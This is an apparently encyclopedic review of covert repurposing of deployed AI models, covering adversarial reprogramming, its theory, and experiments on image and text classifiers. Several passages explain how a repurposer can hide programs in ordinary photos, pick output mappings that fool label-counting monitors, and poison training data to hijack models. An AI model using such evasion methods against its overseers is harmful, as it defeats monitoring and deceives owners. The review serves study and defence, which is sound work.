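# Covert repurposing of deployed AI models: evidence, detection and access control

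## What it means to repurpose a deployed model

Repurposing a deployed model means making it perform a task other than the one its owner deployed it for. A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training process sets from data. An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, and a language model takes text and returns more text. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, and most users never have a copy of the model. Instead, a provider runs it on its own machines, and customers send inputs and receive outputs through a programming interface. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 security studies, distinguishes between the provider, the developer who builds an application on the interface, and the end user who types into the application. These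 three parties can disagree about what the model is for.

A classifier's intended task is defined by its list of labels, but a language model's has to be written down, usually in a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every conversation. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) used such prompts to turn ordinary language models into 21 single-purpose assistants, each with a role and a set of allowed and forbidden behaviours, and then asked them off-topic exam questions. Qwen-3 235B, among the strongest of the 20 downloadable models tested, refused 99% of the questions when they were asked plainly in English, but 29% when the researchers reworded them to look on-topic. An answer can be off-topic and still be correct. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant inside a clinical research platform that should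 answer only questions about configuration and documentation. If a user asks it for treatment advice, the reply could breach regulatory limits even if it is technically correct.

None of those cases involves much secrecy, because anyone can read the off-topic answer in the log. Repurposing is covert when the repurposer hides it from the model's owner, its monitor, its users or a regulator. It matters which, because the same use can be secret from one of them and obvious to another.

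### The common form

Let f be the deployed model, x an input to the new task, and g(x) the answer the repurposer wants. The repurposer looks for two conversions, h_in and h_out, such that

g(x) ≈ h_out(f(h_in(x)))

The first conversion, h_in, turns x into an input that f accepts and processes like any other. The second, h_out, is the output mapping, the repurposer's private rule for turning the model's output into an answer to the new task. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) wrote this form as an equation in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*. They used the term adversarial reprogramming for the case in which h_in adds one learned pattern, the adversarial program, to every input.

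An output monitor, meaning a person or program that judges a model's use from what the model produces, may be unable to detect repurposing. In an invented example, a wildlife charity runs a free classifier that returns one of ten animal names. A stranger wants to use it to read handwritten digits on scanned forms, and has found a coloured border that makes it return "shark" when placed around a picture of a 3 and "ostrich" around a picture of a 7. The other eight digits each have their own animal. If the first form contains the digits 3, 7, 3, the charity's log shows shark, ostrich, shark, just as it would if a visitor had uploaded photographs of those animals. An output monitor can't distinguish the two uses from those three words. Ten animals can stand for ten digits in 3,628,800 different ways, or for something other than digits, and the stranger's key to their meaning stays on the stranger's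 computer. Elsayed and colleagues used an equally arbitrary table in their experiments, where "white shark" meant three squares in a picture and "ostrich" meant ten.

The charity cannot detect the repurposing from the labels alone. If it also keeps the pictures, somebody can look at them and find a digit inside a garish frame, although Elsayed and colleagues hid both the digit and the program in an ordinary-looking photograph, with some loss of accuracy. Ten thousand queries in an hour would also be odd for a wildlife site, whatever the labels, but the charity could infer from this only that something may be wrong, not which task its classifier has been doing.

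The equation can hold even if h_in does all the computing. For example, the repurposer could read each digit with other software and then send the classifier a stock photograph of the matching animal, in which case the classifier would contribute nothing. Repurposing is therefore only interesting when the two conversions take little computation compared with the task. In the 2018 experiments, finding the program took a long optimisation, but afterwards the repurposer only had to add a stored pattern to each image and look up the returned label in a table. The target network did nearly all the computing.

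When a model produces free text, a repurposer often needs no output mapping. If a user persuades a shop's customer-service assistant to write Python, it returns Python, which both the user and the shop can read without a private rule. A repurposer could still have the model answer in a private code. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) made a trained language model compute with abstract symbols, each written as a distinct string of text. A monitor reading a log of such a run could not tell what the computation was about, but could notice that the text was coded because it would look nothing like a conversation with a shop assistant. Hiding a task in text that also looks normal is harder than hiding it behind ten animal names.

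### Levels of access

How much a repurposer can do depends on which parts of the model are within reach.

| Level of access | What it gives the repurposer |
|---|---|
| Final labels or text | Sends inputs and reads the answers |
| Logits | Also reads the raw score the model gives each possible output |
| Input embeddings | Inserts or replaces the vectors into which the model converts its input |
| Activations | Reads or changes the numbers the inner layers compute while the model runs |
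| Weights | Has the whole model, and can calculate how any small change to an input would move the output |

Black-box access covers the top of the table and white-box access the bottom, but researchers draw the line in different places. In *SnatchML*, Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) call an attack that uses logits black-box, even though many services never release them. Logits carry much more information than a label such as "shark", because the ten scores behind that label also show how close the model came to choosing each of the other animals. According to Zhou and colleagues, language model services return text and sometimes log-probabilities (logits rescaled into the logarithms of probabilities), and some return embeddings. A customer can read a returned embedding, but this does not let them put their own vectors into the model, which is the access the third row describes.

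Preparing an attack and using it can also require different levels of access. Elsayed and colleagues used the model's weights to find their adversarial programs, but anyone who has such a program can apply it by uploading images. Preparation does not strictly require the weights either. *Three Paper Thursday*, Shepherd's short review of the early work, describes how a 2020 team used only inputs and outputs to repurpose two commercial image services for medical classification, at a cost of less than $24.

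### Who repurposes, and from whom they hide

An outsider who repurposes a model through a service hides this from the model's owner and the owner's monitor. The motive may be free computing. Elsayed and colleagues, for example, imagined someone using the classifier behind an online photo service to solve captchas, the picture puzzles that keep automated programs from opening accounts. Or the outsider may want to perform a task that the provider's rules forbid. Ghorbel and colleagues add the possibility that the attacker wants the misuse to be discovered eventually, to frame the owner for running an illegal service.

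A supplier intervenes earlier, before the model is deployed. *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes an adversary who adds doctored examples to the training data so that the finished model performs a second, hijacking task alongside its intended one. To hide this from the owner, the supplier must make the doctored data resemble the rest and keep the model as good at its original task as the owner expects. Zhou and colleagues list pre-trained models, add-on modules and the software that loads models as other components through which a supplier can tamper with a model. This case stretches the definition of repurposing a little because the supplier influences the weights, but that happens before deployment, and nobody needs to change them afterwards.

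The third kind of repurposer is the model's owner. Ghorbel and colleagues describe a company or public authority that buys an emotion-recognition model from a reputable vendor for its security cameras, then uses the model's internal features to recognise individuals or track members of a minority. The owner hides this use from the regulator and from the people on camera. The owner can read every activation, and neither the model nor the video changes, so an inspector who examines either will find what the paperwork describes. Any monitor also works for the owner. Security research has paid this case little attention. In Zhou and colleagues' classification, a dishonest provider typically deceives paying customers by reading their data, substituting a different model or misreporting usage.

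### Neighbouring attacks

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model produce a mistake. For instance, a sticker can make a self-driving car react to a stop sign that is not there. The attacker wants a wrong answer, sometimes a specific one chosen in advance. Adversarial reprogramming uses similar mathematics but is harder, because the repurposer wants the model to do a different task correctly, including on inputs whose answers the repurposer does not know. The repurposer must find one pattern that works when added to every input. The pattern only needs to be small or invisible if somebody is inspecting the inputs.

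Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new data, also gives a model new tasks, but it changes the weights, so it falls outside the definition.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection are harder to separate from repurposing. A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its provider trained it to refuse. This may not change the task, since a general assistant that answers a forbidden question is still answering questions. A model can also be repurposed without overcoming any refusal, as with the digit reader in the example above. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, e-mail or document that the model will process for someone else. Zhou and colleagues observe that jailbreak research assumes a malicious user and an honest provider, while injection research assumes a malicious third party and a harmless user. Both terms therefore describe who attacks whom,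 whereas repurposing describes which task the model ends up doing. One incident can be both an attack of this kind and a repurposing, and Zhou and colleagues list hijacking the task among the aims of injected content. Current models have no mechanism that enforces a boundary between the developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of a retrieved web page, which all reach the model as one sequence.

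### Parasitic computing and weird machines

Borrowing someone else's system for a private computation predates the work on neural networks. Elsayed and colleagues classed their attack as a form of parasitic computing, which exploits quirks of network protocols to make a system solve a problem it was not designed for. In the original demonstration, in 2001, one computer sent messages to web servers on three continents, each containing a possible solution to a logic puzzle. A server checks every incoming message for damage by adding up its contents and comparing the total with a number in the header. The sender chose that number so that only a correct solution would pass. Servers dropped the other messages without a reply. The messages that passed made no sense as requests for a web page, so the servers answered them with an error. The sender took this error to mean that the solution was correct,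 which was in effect an output mapping, while the server's owner would have found a failed page request in the log. The sender did not break into any of the servers. The scheme was useless in practice because sending the messages took more computing than it saved.

A related idea in software security is the "weird machine", which an attacker finds inside a program when carefully made inputs let them use fragments of the program's own code as instructions. The phrase dates from a 2009 talk, according to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) argue in *Exploit Programming* that an exploit is a program for such a machine, and a proof by construction that the target can perform a computation its designers had thought impossible. Elsayed and colleagues saw neural networks behaving in the same way, although a reprogrammed network gives no control over the computer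 it runs on.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because conventional exploits mostly depend on a bug, and whether a program has a bug depends on what it was meant to do. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* treats a program as an imperfect imitation of an intended machine. It calls a state "weird" when it corresponds to nothing in that machine, not even to a step between two legitimate states. A flaw therefore can't be defined without first describing the flawless version. The charity's classifier does every multiplication correctly, so it has gone wrong only if its specification was "name the animal in a photograph" rather than "return a label for any image", and only the charity can say which it meant.

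### One family, and the trouble with "unintended"

Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in their survey, *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, that model reprogramming, prompt tuning and ordinary prompting are one operation with different settings, although they developed in separate research communities with conflicting vocabularies. All three leave the weights unchanged and fit the form given above. They differ in whether the added material is learned or written by hand, where it enters the model, how it combines with the input, and whether the output needs translating afterwards. Model reprogramming learns a pattern, applies it to the input or its embeddings, and usually needs a mapping from old labels to new ones. Prompt tuning learns a soft prompt, a short sequence of vectors that don't correspond to words, and places it before the embedded input or in deeper layers. Prompting uses words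 written by a person, and the answer often needs no translation. This view makes the problem larger, because it implies that somebody who shows a chatbot a few worked examples and then asks a question has reprogrammed it, with the examples as the program.

This is a convincing way to sort methods, and it gives a reason to expect that findings about one branch will bear on the others, but it doesn't help to find misuse. Ye and colleagues define reprogrammability as the capacity of a fixed network to take on tasks outside its original training task. That test is clear for an animal classifier, but a language model's original training task is to predict the next piece of text, and hardly anybody deploys one for that. Taken strictly, the definition therefore counts nearly every use of a chatbot as repurposing, including all the uses its provider advertises.

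The theory of what such models can compute does not separate intended use from repurposing either. Lewandowski and colleagues found a system prompt under which one of Meta's Llama 4 models correctly executes all 1,857 rules of a system that can simulate any computer program, given enough memory. This means the model can in principle perform any computable task, though not necessarily efficiently, so "tasks it was not built to do" cannot be a mathematical category. For a general-purpose model, people define the intended uses through the developer's system prompt, the provider's usage policy, or a law. A question about drug doses is ordinary use in a hospital pharmacy's assistant but out of scope in the clinical research platform described earlier, even if both run on the same weights and return identical answers.

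## Theory: why a frozen network can be made to do a different task

A chatbot is built to follow instructions, so it is unsurprising that it can follow ones its owner did not foresee. An image classifier takes no instructions, and putting a pattern around a picture only changes the numbers the classifier receives as input. It is not obvious why this should change the task it performs, and for the simplest models it doesn't.

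### Why a linear model resists

A linear model multiplies each number in its input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If x is the data, p the added pattern and w the list of weights, the score is

w·(x + p) = w·x + w·p

The term w·p is the same for every input, so, as Elsayed and colleagues concluded, a pattern can push a linear model towards one answer but cannot change how the model weighs the data. If the wildlife charity's classifier were linear, a border could add five points to every "shark" score. The classifier would then answer "shark" more often, but the same pixels would count for and against that answer as before. The pattern helps only if w already separates the new classes and the threshold between them is in the wrong place.

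In a nonlinear model the constant and the data can interact. Many image networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on their total if it is positive and otherwise output zero. Take two such units, with data x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and add their outputs:

max(0, x₁ + c₁) + max(0, x₂ + c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the constants that the pattern contributes. With both at 0, the output is x₁ + x₂. Setting c₂ to −1 holds the second unit at zero whatever x₂ is, so the output is x₁. Setting c₁ to −1 instead makes the output x₂. The constants therefore determine which data affect the output. In the first layer, the frames that Elsayed and colleagues learned likewise only shifted the constant inside each unit, and the later layers carried out the rest of the computation.

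### How far one pattern can lower the loss

Nonlinearity is necessary, but it does not guarantee that a single pattern will work for every input. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, estimated how much one pattern can achieve. Let xᵢ be an example of the new task with a blank margin around it, and tᵢ the old label that stands for its correct answer, such as "ostrich" for a 7. The loss ℓ(xᵢ, tᵢ) is a number that is large when the network gives tᵢ a low probability. The adversarial program δ is a list of pixel values between −1 and 1 that fills the margin, and the repurposer wants the δ with the lowest average loss over n examples:

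L(δ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + δ, tᵢ)

The first step is to replace each loss by a straight-line approximation. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss for example i, which gives, for every pixel in the margin, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. Writing g for the average of these gradients (from here on, g no longer stands for the new task), we get

L(δ) ≈ L(0) + δ·g

Since L(0) is fixed, only δ·g matters. It is a sum over pixels, δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + …, so the repurposer can set each pixel separately. Where gⱼ is positive, raising the pixel raises the loss, and the best value is −1. Where gⱼ is negative, the best value is +1. Therefore

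δ* = −sign(g)  and  δ*·g = −Σⱼ |gⱼ| = −‖g‖₁

The loss falls by the L1 norm of the average gradient g, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If the repurposer may change each pixel by at most ε instead of 1, the loss falls by ε‖g‖₁.

The approximation is accurate for small patterns or for functions with little curvature, whereas an adversarial program may use the full range of pixel values. When Zheng and colleagues searched for real programs, they took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. The formula is better at identifying what helps than at forecasting accuracy. It helps to have many pixels, and it helps if the gradients of different examples do not cancel when averaged. Zheng and colleagues measure the cancelling by the gradient alignment

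r = ‖g‖₁ / ((1/n) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖₁)

which runs from 0 to 1. Three pairs of gradients show how it behaves:

| Gradients | Average g | ‖g‖₁ | Mean of the two norms | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The value of r is 1 exactly when no pixel has a positive gradient for one example and a negative gradient for another. Orthogonal gradients are not enough, although Zheng and colleagues argue that they are, using the pair (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also orthogonal, but their second entries have opposite signs, so r is less than 1. Random gradients for large images are nearly orthogonal, but if their entries are independent and normally distributed around zero, r is still only about 1/√n for n examples, or 3% for a thousand.

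The linear model is consistent with this. With two classes, all its gradients are multiples of w, with opposite signs for the two classes. Once the pattern has set the best threshold, the gradients cancel completely and r is 0.

Zheng and colleagues tested the theory on 14 combinations of network and task, each with ten classes, so that guessing would score about 10%. An EfficientNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, classified 5.3% of handwritten Chinese digits correctly before the program was added and 98.1% afterwards. A small network trained on Chinese digits reached 19.1% on the Arabic digits of the MNIST collection, which the researchers had expected to be an easier job. In general, similarity between the old and new tasks had little effect. Zheng and colleagues suggest that reprogramming works when the network has learned a complicated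 function and the new task is simple. Reducing the total image size from 224 by 224 pixels to 64 by 64 lowered the EfficientNet's accuracy on MNIST from 90.6% to 70.6%.

Across the 14 tasks, accuracy and alignment after optimisation had a correlation of 0.98. Final alignment, r, ranged from 3.4%, about what a thousand unrelated gradients would give, to 21%. Alignment before optimisation had no significant correlation with accuracy. The two networks with the highest starting alignment, 92% and 93%, were trained on Chinese digits and ended at 22% and 19% accuracy on MNIST. This is probably because an unprogrammed network tends to put nearly all the new pictures into one or a few classes, so nearly all the gradients point away from those classes. Following them lowers the loss but doesn't help the network tell one digit from another, much like moving the threshold of a linear model.

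This limits the use of r for prediction. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, call the correlation after optimisation unsurprising and doubt that it could be used to forecast success. To check whether a model was vulnerable, its owner would have to reprogram it before computing r, and would by then already know the accuracy. The final r also depends on where the search stopped. If it stopped at a minimum of the loss inside the pixel limits, the average gradient would be zero, and so would r, however well the program worked.

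### Random weights and trained weights

Englert and Lazić took a different approach and proved that programs exist for a whole class of networks. They considered a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of k ReLU units:

N(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x)

The network's weights are random. The entries of each wⱼ are drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, and each aⱼ is 1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. The new task is to distinguish noisy copies of a template φ from noisy copies of its negative. Each of the template's d entries is either 1/√d or −1/√d. A positive example is ρφ with the sign of each entry flipped with probability ½ − τ, and a negative example is −ρφ with the same kind of noise. When τ is close to zero, the examples are almost pure noise, so the task is hard.

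To build the program, Englert and Lazić sort the units by whether they help with this task. Unit j moves the output in the right direction if aⱼ(wⱼ·φ) is positive and in the wrong direction if it is negative. They then choose a pattern p for which wⱼ·p is 0 for every helpful unit and a large negative number for every unhelpful one. The pattern switches off the unhelpful units, as setting c₂ = −1 did on a smaller scale. Finding p means solving k equations in d unknowns, which is possible with probability 1 as long as k is no larger than d.

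The theorem describes what happens as the number of inputs grows. Let the width k grow as d^κ, the size ρ of the examples no faster than d^β, and the difficulty 1/τ no faster than d^γ, though still without limit, where all three exponents lie between 0 and 1. If

β < 1 − κ/2  and  γ < κ/2

then, for large enough d, the expected accuracy over the random weights is as close to 100% as one likes. The condition on β keeps the unhelpful units off. An example typically adds about ρ/√d to a unit's total, and this must stay below the roughly √(2d/k) that the program subtracts. The condition on γ is about noise: each unit carries only a faint signal, of relative strength τ, and combining k of them improves it by a factor of about √k. For a width of √d, then, ρ must grow more slowly than d^¾ and 1/τ more slowly than d^¼.

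Englert and Lazić also proved that training can make reprogramming fail. They trained the same kind of network, in theory and for an unlimited time, on data in which any two examples of one class have a positive dot product and any two of different classes a zero or negative one. Under mild conditions on the starting weights, every hidden unit ends up pointing in one of two directions, one per class, or fades to nothing. Suppose the repurposer has fixed in advance which old label stands for which new one. For about half of all templates, no program can then achieve an accuracy above

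½ + ½ exp(−2dτ² cos²θ)

where θ is the angle between the template and the difference of the two directions. If θ stays fixed and τ shrinks more slowly than 1/√d, this approaches a coin toss as d grows. The words "in advance" matter, because a repurposer who knows the template can swap the two labels, and the bound no longer applies. Still, the reason for the failure is instructive. Training has reduced many different units to copies of two, and the program has few left to choose between.

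The theorems seem to imply the opposite of what the experiments found. Elsayed and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues easily reprogrammed several trained networks, but most of their untrained ones were hard to reprogram. Englert and Lazić attribute much of this difficulty to poor scaling. The networks they tested contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing between layers in a sensible range, but in an untrained network these layers do nothing by default. After calibrating them on 50 images of random noise, without changing the weights, Englert and Lazić could reprogram untrained networks to read digits. The failure theorem has less support, since it covers two-layer networks trained endlessly on idealised data, and they left testing whether long training has this effect in practice to future work. A network that has learned to distinguish a thousand kinds of object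 presumably keeps far more than two directions, which would agree with Zheng and colleagues' suggestion that a complicated function is easier to reprogram.

### What a prefix can change in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which attention layers compute each position's new value as a weighted average over the positions in the text. A repurposer can place a soft prompt before the input, or use prefix tuning, which inserts learned vectors at the start of every layer and can therefore do anything a soft prompt can. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi) shows that within a single attention layer, both methods have a limit much like that of the linear model.

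Let Aᵢⱼ be the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The shares are positive and add up to 1. A prefix vector s takes a share bᵢ for itself, and every other share shrinks in proportion:

new Aᵢⱼ = (1 − bᵢ) Aᵢⱼ

If a word gave three others 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention and the prefix takes half, they are left with 30%, 15% and 5%. The ratios do not change. If the layer's output at position i was tᵢ, it becomes

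new tᵢ = bᵢVs + (1 − bᵢ) tᵢ

where V is a fixed matrix. The prefix mixes in a constant vector, Vs, and the text affects only the amount. Retraining the weights, by contrast, can make a word attend to different words altogether. A prefix does have some influence on attention in the next layer, because the next layer's input includes the constant, but each term it adds there depends on one position at a time and not on how two positions relate.

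Petrov and colleagues tested this on small transformers. They trained a one-layer model to sort ten numbers into ascending order, and it was correct 91% of the time. Retraining all the weights for descending order gave 85% accuracy, while training only a prefix, with the weights frozen, gave 0%. Another model was trained on four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two) with nothing to indicate which was wanted, and it chose among them roughly at random. A prefix could select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix also combined two known skills, sorting the numbers and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% on a task that needed a new skill, replacing each number with a count of how often it occurred. A small update to the weights of a similar model, with exactly as many adjustable numbers as the prefix, learned the counting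 task to 92% accuracy, so the prefix cannot have failed because it had too few of them.

On this evidence, prefixes bring out what a model has already learned and add little new. Petrov and colleagues caution that they studied toy models and that the limits may not carry over to large ones. Even if the limits do carry over, they give an owner little protection, because a large language model can already translate, write programs and answer medical questions, and a repurposer only has to select the right skill.

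Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a compatible conclusion from probability theory. They treat a trained network as a predictor that has learned a range of possible tasks and uses the prompt as evidence about which one it faces. On this account, no prompt can make the network perform certain tasks, and only changing its weights will. For example, a predictor trained only on coins with a constant bias will come to predict mostly heads after a long run of heads. But if heads and tails strictly alternate, it will only learn to predict each with roughly equal probability, as it would for a fair coin.

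### Universality and its price

Other theorems appear to contradict this. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved that there is a single transformer that can approximate any sequence-to-sequence function as closely as desired, given a suitable prompt, provided the function's output never changes too fast. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute every computable function, each with its own prompt. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, showed that one attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function on a sphere.

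These proofs show only that a suitable transformer exists. The mathematician chooses its weights as well as the prompt, but a repurposer has to take the weights as they are. Wang and colleagues show that no prompt of any length can make a given single layer reproduce certain sets of examples. The prompts can also be impractically long. In the result for one attention head, on the smallest sphere the theorem covers, the length that guarantees a given accuracy grows as the inverse 378th power of the permitted error. Lewandowski and colleagues' prompt for a Llama 4 model is more relevant evidence of universality, because Meta had trained that model for ordinary use.

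Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, do without tailor-made weights. Their transformer has one attention layer and random weights, and with probability 1 a soft prompt exists that makes it approximate any function of a broad class, again one whose output cannot jump. The construction rests on an old statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which guesses a function's value at x from n known values y₁, …, yₙ at points x₁, …, xₙ:

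estimate(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²) / Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²)

Nearby points count for more, and h sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. Attention is also a weighted average with exponential weights, so Hsu and Lai solve a small system of linear equations for each known point to find a prompt vector that receives the right amount of attention from x and contributes the value yᵢ. With random weights, the equations are almost surely solvable.

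The result does not conflict with the limit on a single attention layer, because the input here is only one item, x. There are no ratios between words to preserve, and almost all of x's attention goes to the prompt. With many prompt vectors, the output is a mixture of many constants, and x determines the proportions. Petrov and colleagues found, however, that with prefixes learned in practice, the division of attention among the prefix vectors hardly varied with the input.

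Hsu and Lai's construction, however, requires knowing the n answers before writing the prompt, and the network only interpolates between them. A repurposer who has those answers could do the interpolation without the network. Greater accuracy also requires a much longer prompt. For a function whose output changes at a limited rate, the average squared error falls roughly as n^(−2/(2+D)), where D is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. Halving the error takes about four times as many prompt vectors when D is 2 and 64 times as many when D is 10.

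Proving that a suitable prompt exists does not show that training will find it. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) makes this objection to the proof for one attention head, which builds its prefixes by hand and includes no optimisation. Training can fall far short, as in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where prefix tuning on a GPT-2 model with random weights barely did better than always giving the most common answer.

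There are also limits that hold for every transformer, whatever its weights. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) proved that the number of question-and-answer pairs a prompt can reliably make a model reproduce grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. If the size of the prompt vectors is limited, there is also a maximum number of pairs, however long the prompt. Hsu and Lai's proof avoids this ceiling by letting the vectors grow with n. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) measured a similar limit in existing models by optimising soft prompts until a frozen model produced a chosen text word for word. The length of the longest text that could be produced this way grew in proportion to the prompt's length, at between a fifth and a tenth of the theoretical maximum rate.

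A soft prompt can produce more distinct outputs than a text prompt of the same length. Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, with each of the 32,000 tokens (words and word fragments) in its vocabulary, one at a time, and got 24,426 different continuations. When they varied a single soft vector instead, they found at least 46,812, and their search was not exhaustive. A repurposer does not have this advantage on a service that accepts only text.

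### What the theory leaves out

Most of these results assume that the repurposer can calculate gradients or solve equations in the weights. They do not give the number of queries needed to find a program through a black-box service. Zheng and colleagues leave open how the number of classes affects success.

The theory's largest omission is detectability. The loss L(δ) measures only whether the answers are right, and the theorems on transformers concern only whether a suitable prompt exists. The closest thing to concealment is the limit ε in the first-order model. If a program may change each pixel by only a hundredth of the full amount, the loss falls by only a hundredth as much, so a fainter pattern needs larger or better aligned gradients to achieve the same reduction. But ε limits only how visible the pattern is in the picture, and the owner may be watching the output labels instead. Suppose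 one in fifty of the wildlife charity's usual visitors uploads a shark, and one in ten of the stranger's digits is a 3, which the program maps to "shark". In the log, the stranger's queries will then be labelled "shark" five times as often as the usual ones, even if the program is invisible. To hide from a monitor that counts labels, the stranger would have to choose an output mapping that keeps the usual frequencies, and neither Zheng and colleagues nor Englert and Lazić calculate how much accuracy would be lost.

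## Experiments that reprogram classifiers through their inputs

The experiments came first, and most of the theory was developed to explain them. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues took six ImageNet-trained image networks from a public library and made each one perform tasks it had not been trained to do.

### The 2018 experiments

Elsayed and colleagues first reprogrammed image classifiers to count squares. They generated pictures 36 pixels wide, each with one to ten white squares scattered over a grid. They put each picture in the middle of an image 299 pixels wide and filled the rest, almost 99% of the area, with the adversarial program. They fixed the output mapping beforehand by taking ImageNet's first ten labels in order, so "tench", a fish, stood for one square. An optimiser then adjusted only the program until the network gave the right label for each number of squares. For the Inception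 V3 network, this took 100,000 steps with 200 pictures in each.

They did the same with MNIST's handwritten digits and with CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles. Each task has ten classes, so random guessing would score about 10%.

| New task | Accuracy across the six networks |
|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6% to 99.99% |
| MNIST digits | 95.0% to 97.5% |
| MNIST digits with shuffled pixels | 96.8% to 97.2% |
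| CIFAR-10 photographs | 58.6% to 69.1% |
| MNIST digits, networks with random weights | 10% to 45% for five, 93% for the sixth |

The accuracies for digits and photographs were measured on pictures that the optimiser had not used, so the frame can't have just memorised the answers. The networks did worst on CIFAR-10, although it was the task most like their own, since ImageNet also contains ships, dogs and frogs. Elsayed and colleagues note that simple fully connected networks reach about the same accuracy on CIFAR-10. They could not tell whether this is the best a frame can do or whether the optimiser had failed to find a better one.

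Elsayed and colleagues tested whether the networks could classify digits because they had already learned to detect strokes and curves in photographs. They shuffled the pixels of every digit in the same way, which left no visible shape, and accuracy hardly changed. The networks with random weights mostly failed, which Englert and Lazić later traced largely to poor scaling.

The researchers also attacked a version of Inception V3 hardened by adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the network learns to resist them. Under a program, the hardened network classified digits with 97.5% accuracy, the same as the ordinary version. Adversarial training prepares a network for small changes to familiar pictures, but a frame can use the full range of pixel values around an unfamiliar one.

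Elsayed and colleagues then tried to hide the program and the digit inside it. In separate tests, they shrank the frame and made it nearly invisible. The program still worked, but less accurately. Finally, they shuffled the digit's pixels, reduced the digit and program to a small fraction of their strength, and added both to an ordinary photograph. The network still read the digits, again with lower accuracy. This would deceive a monitor who inspects one picture. However, the researchers used the same photograph for every digit, so a monitor who compared the pictures would have seen it thousands of times.

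### From pictures to text

Words can't be adjusted slightly the way pixels can, so Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, used a replacement table to reprogram text classifiers. The table replaces each word or letter with a word from the victim model's vocabulary, based on a window of five that includes its neighbours. One experiment used a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. The new task was to identify which of five languages a surname comes from. The table turned "Murphy" into a string of nine words that included "world", "city" and "university". The network classified the string as a question about a location, and the output mapping translated "location" as "Scottish".

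When the attacker had access to the weights, accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 99.7% over 15 combinations of network, old task and new task. Neekhara and colleagues also tried a black-box version in which the attacker sees only the final label. The program tried replacements and received a reward of +1 when the translated label was right and −1 when it was wrong. Accuracy in this version was 69% to 95%, but training needed careful tuning and the attacker still had to know the victim's vocabulary. In either version, an output monitor would have recorded only question types, though the questions themselves were gibberish.

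Three years later, the same group reprogrammed image classifiers to sort text and DNA sequences. In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021) represented each word as a small square of coloured pixels and arranged the squares in order to fill a picture. An optimiser with access to the network's weights learned the colours. Four networks trained on ImageNet then classified restaurant reviews, film reviews, news stories, encyclopedia entries and DNA sequences. The best result was on DNA, where a vision transformer found the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes with 95.3% accuracy, using only 2,700 training sequences. The best text-style network trained from scratch on the same data reached 93.3%.

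They also measured how much accuracy falls when the inputs are disguised from someone who inspects the pictures, which the 2018 paper shows only in a graph. They added the coloured squares faintly to a real photograph, changing no pixel by more than a tenth of its range. The vision transformer's accuracy on the gene boundaries fell only from 95.3% to 95.1%. ResNet-50, another of the four networks, fell from 93.3% to 81.3% on restaurant reviews, and EfficientNet fell from 96.8% to 79.5% on the encyclopedia entries. The loss can therefore be negligible or large, depending on the task and the network.

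Another test is relevant to the levels of access described earlier. Neekhara and colleagues used only three of ImageNet's thousand labels for the encyclopedia task, which has 14 categories. Someone who saw only the top label could therefore distinguish at most three categories. The vision transformer still reached 96.3% accuracy when a learned formula translated the probabilities of the three labels into the 14 categories.

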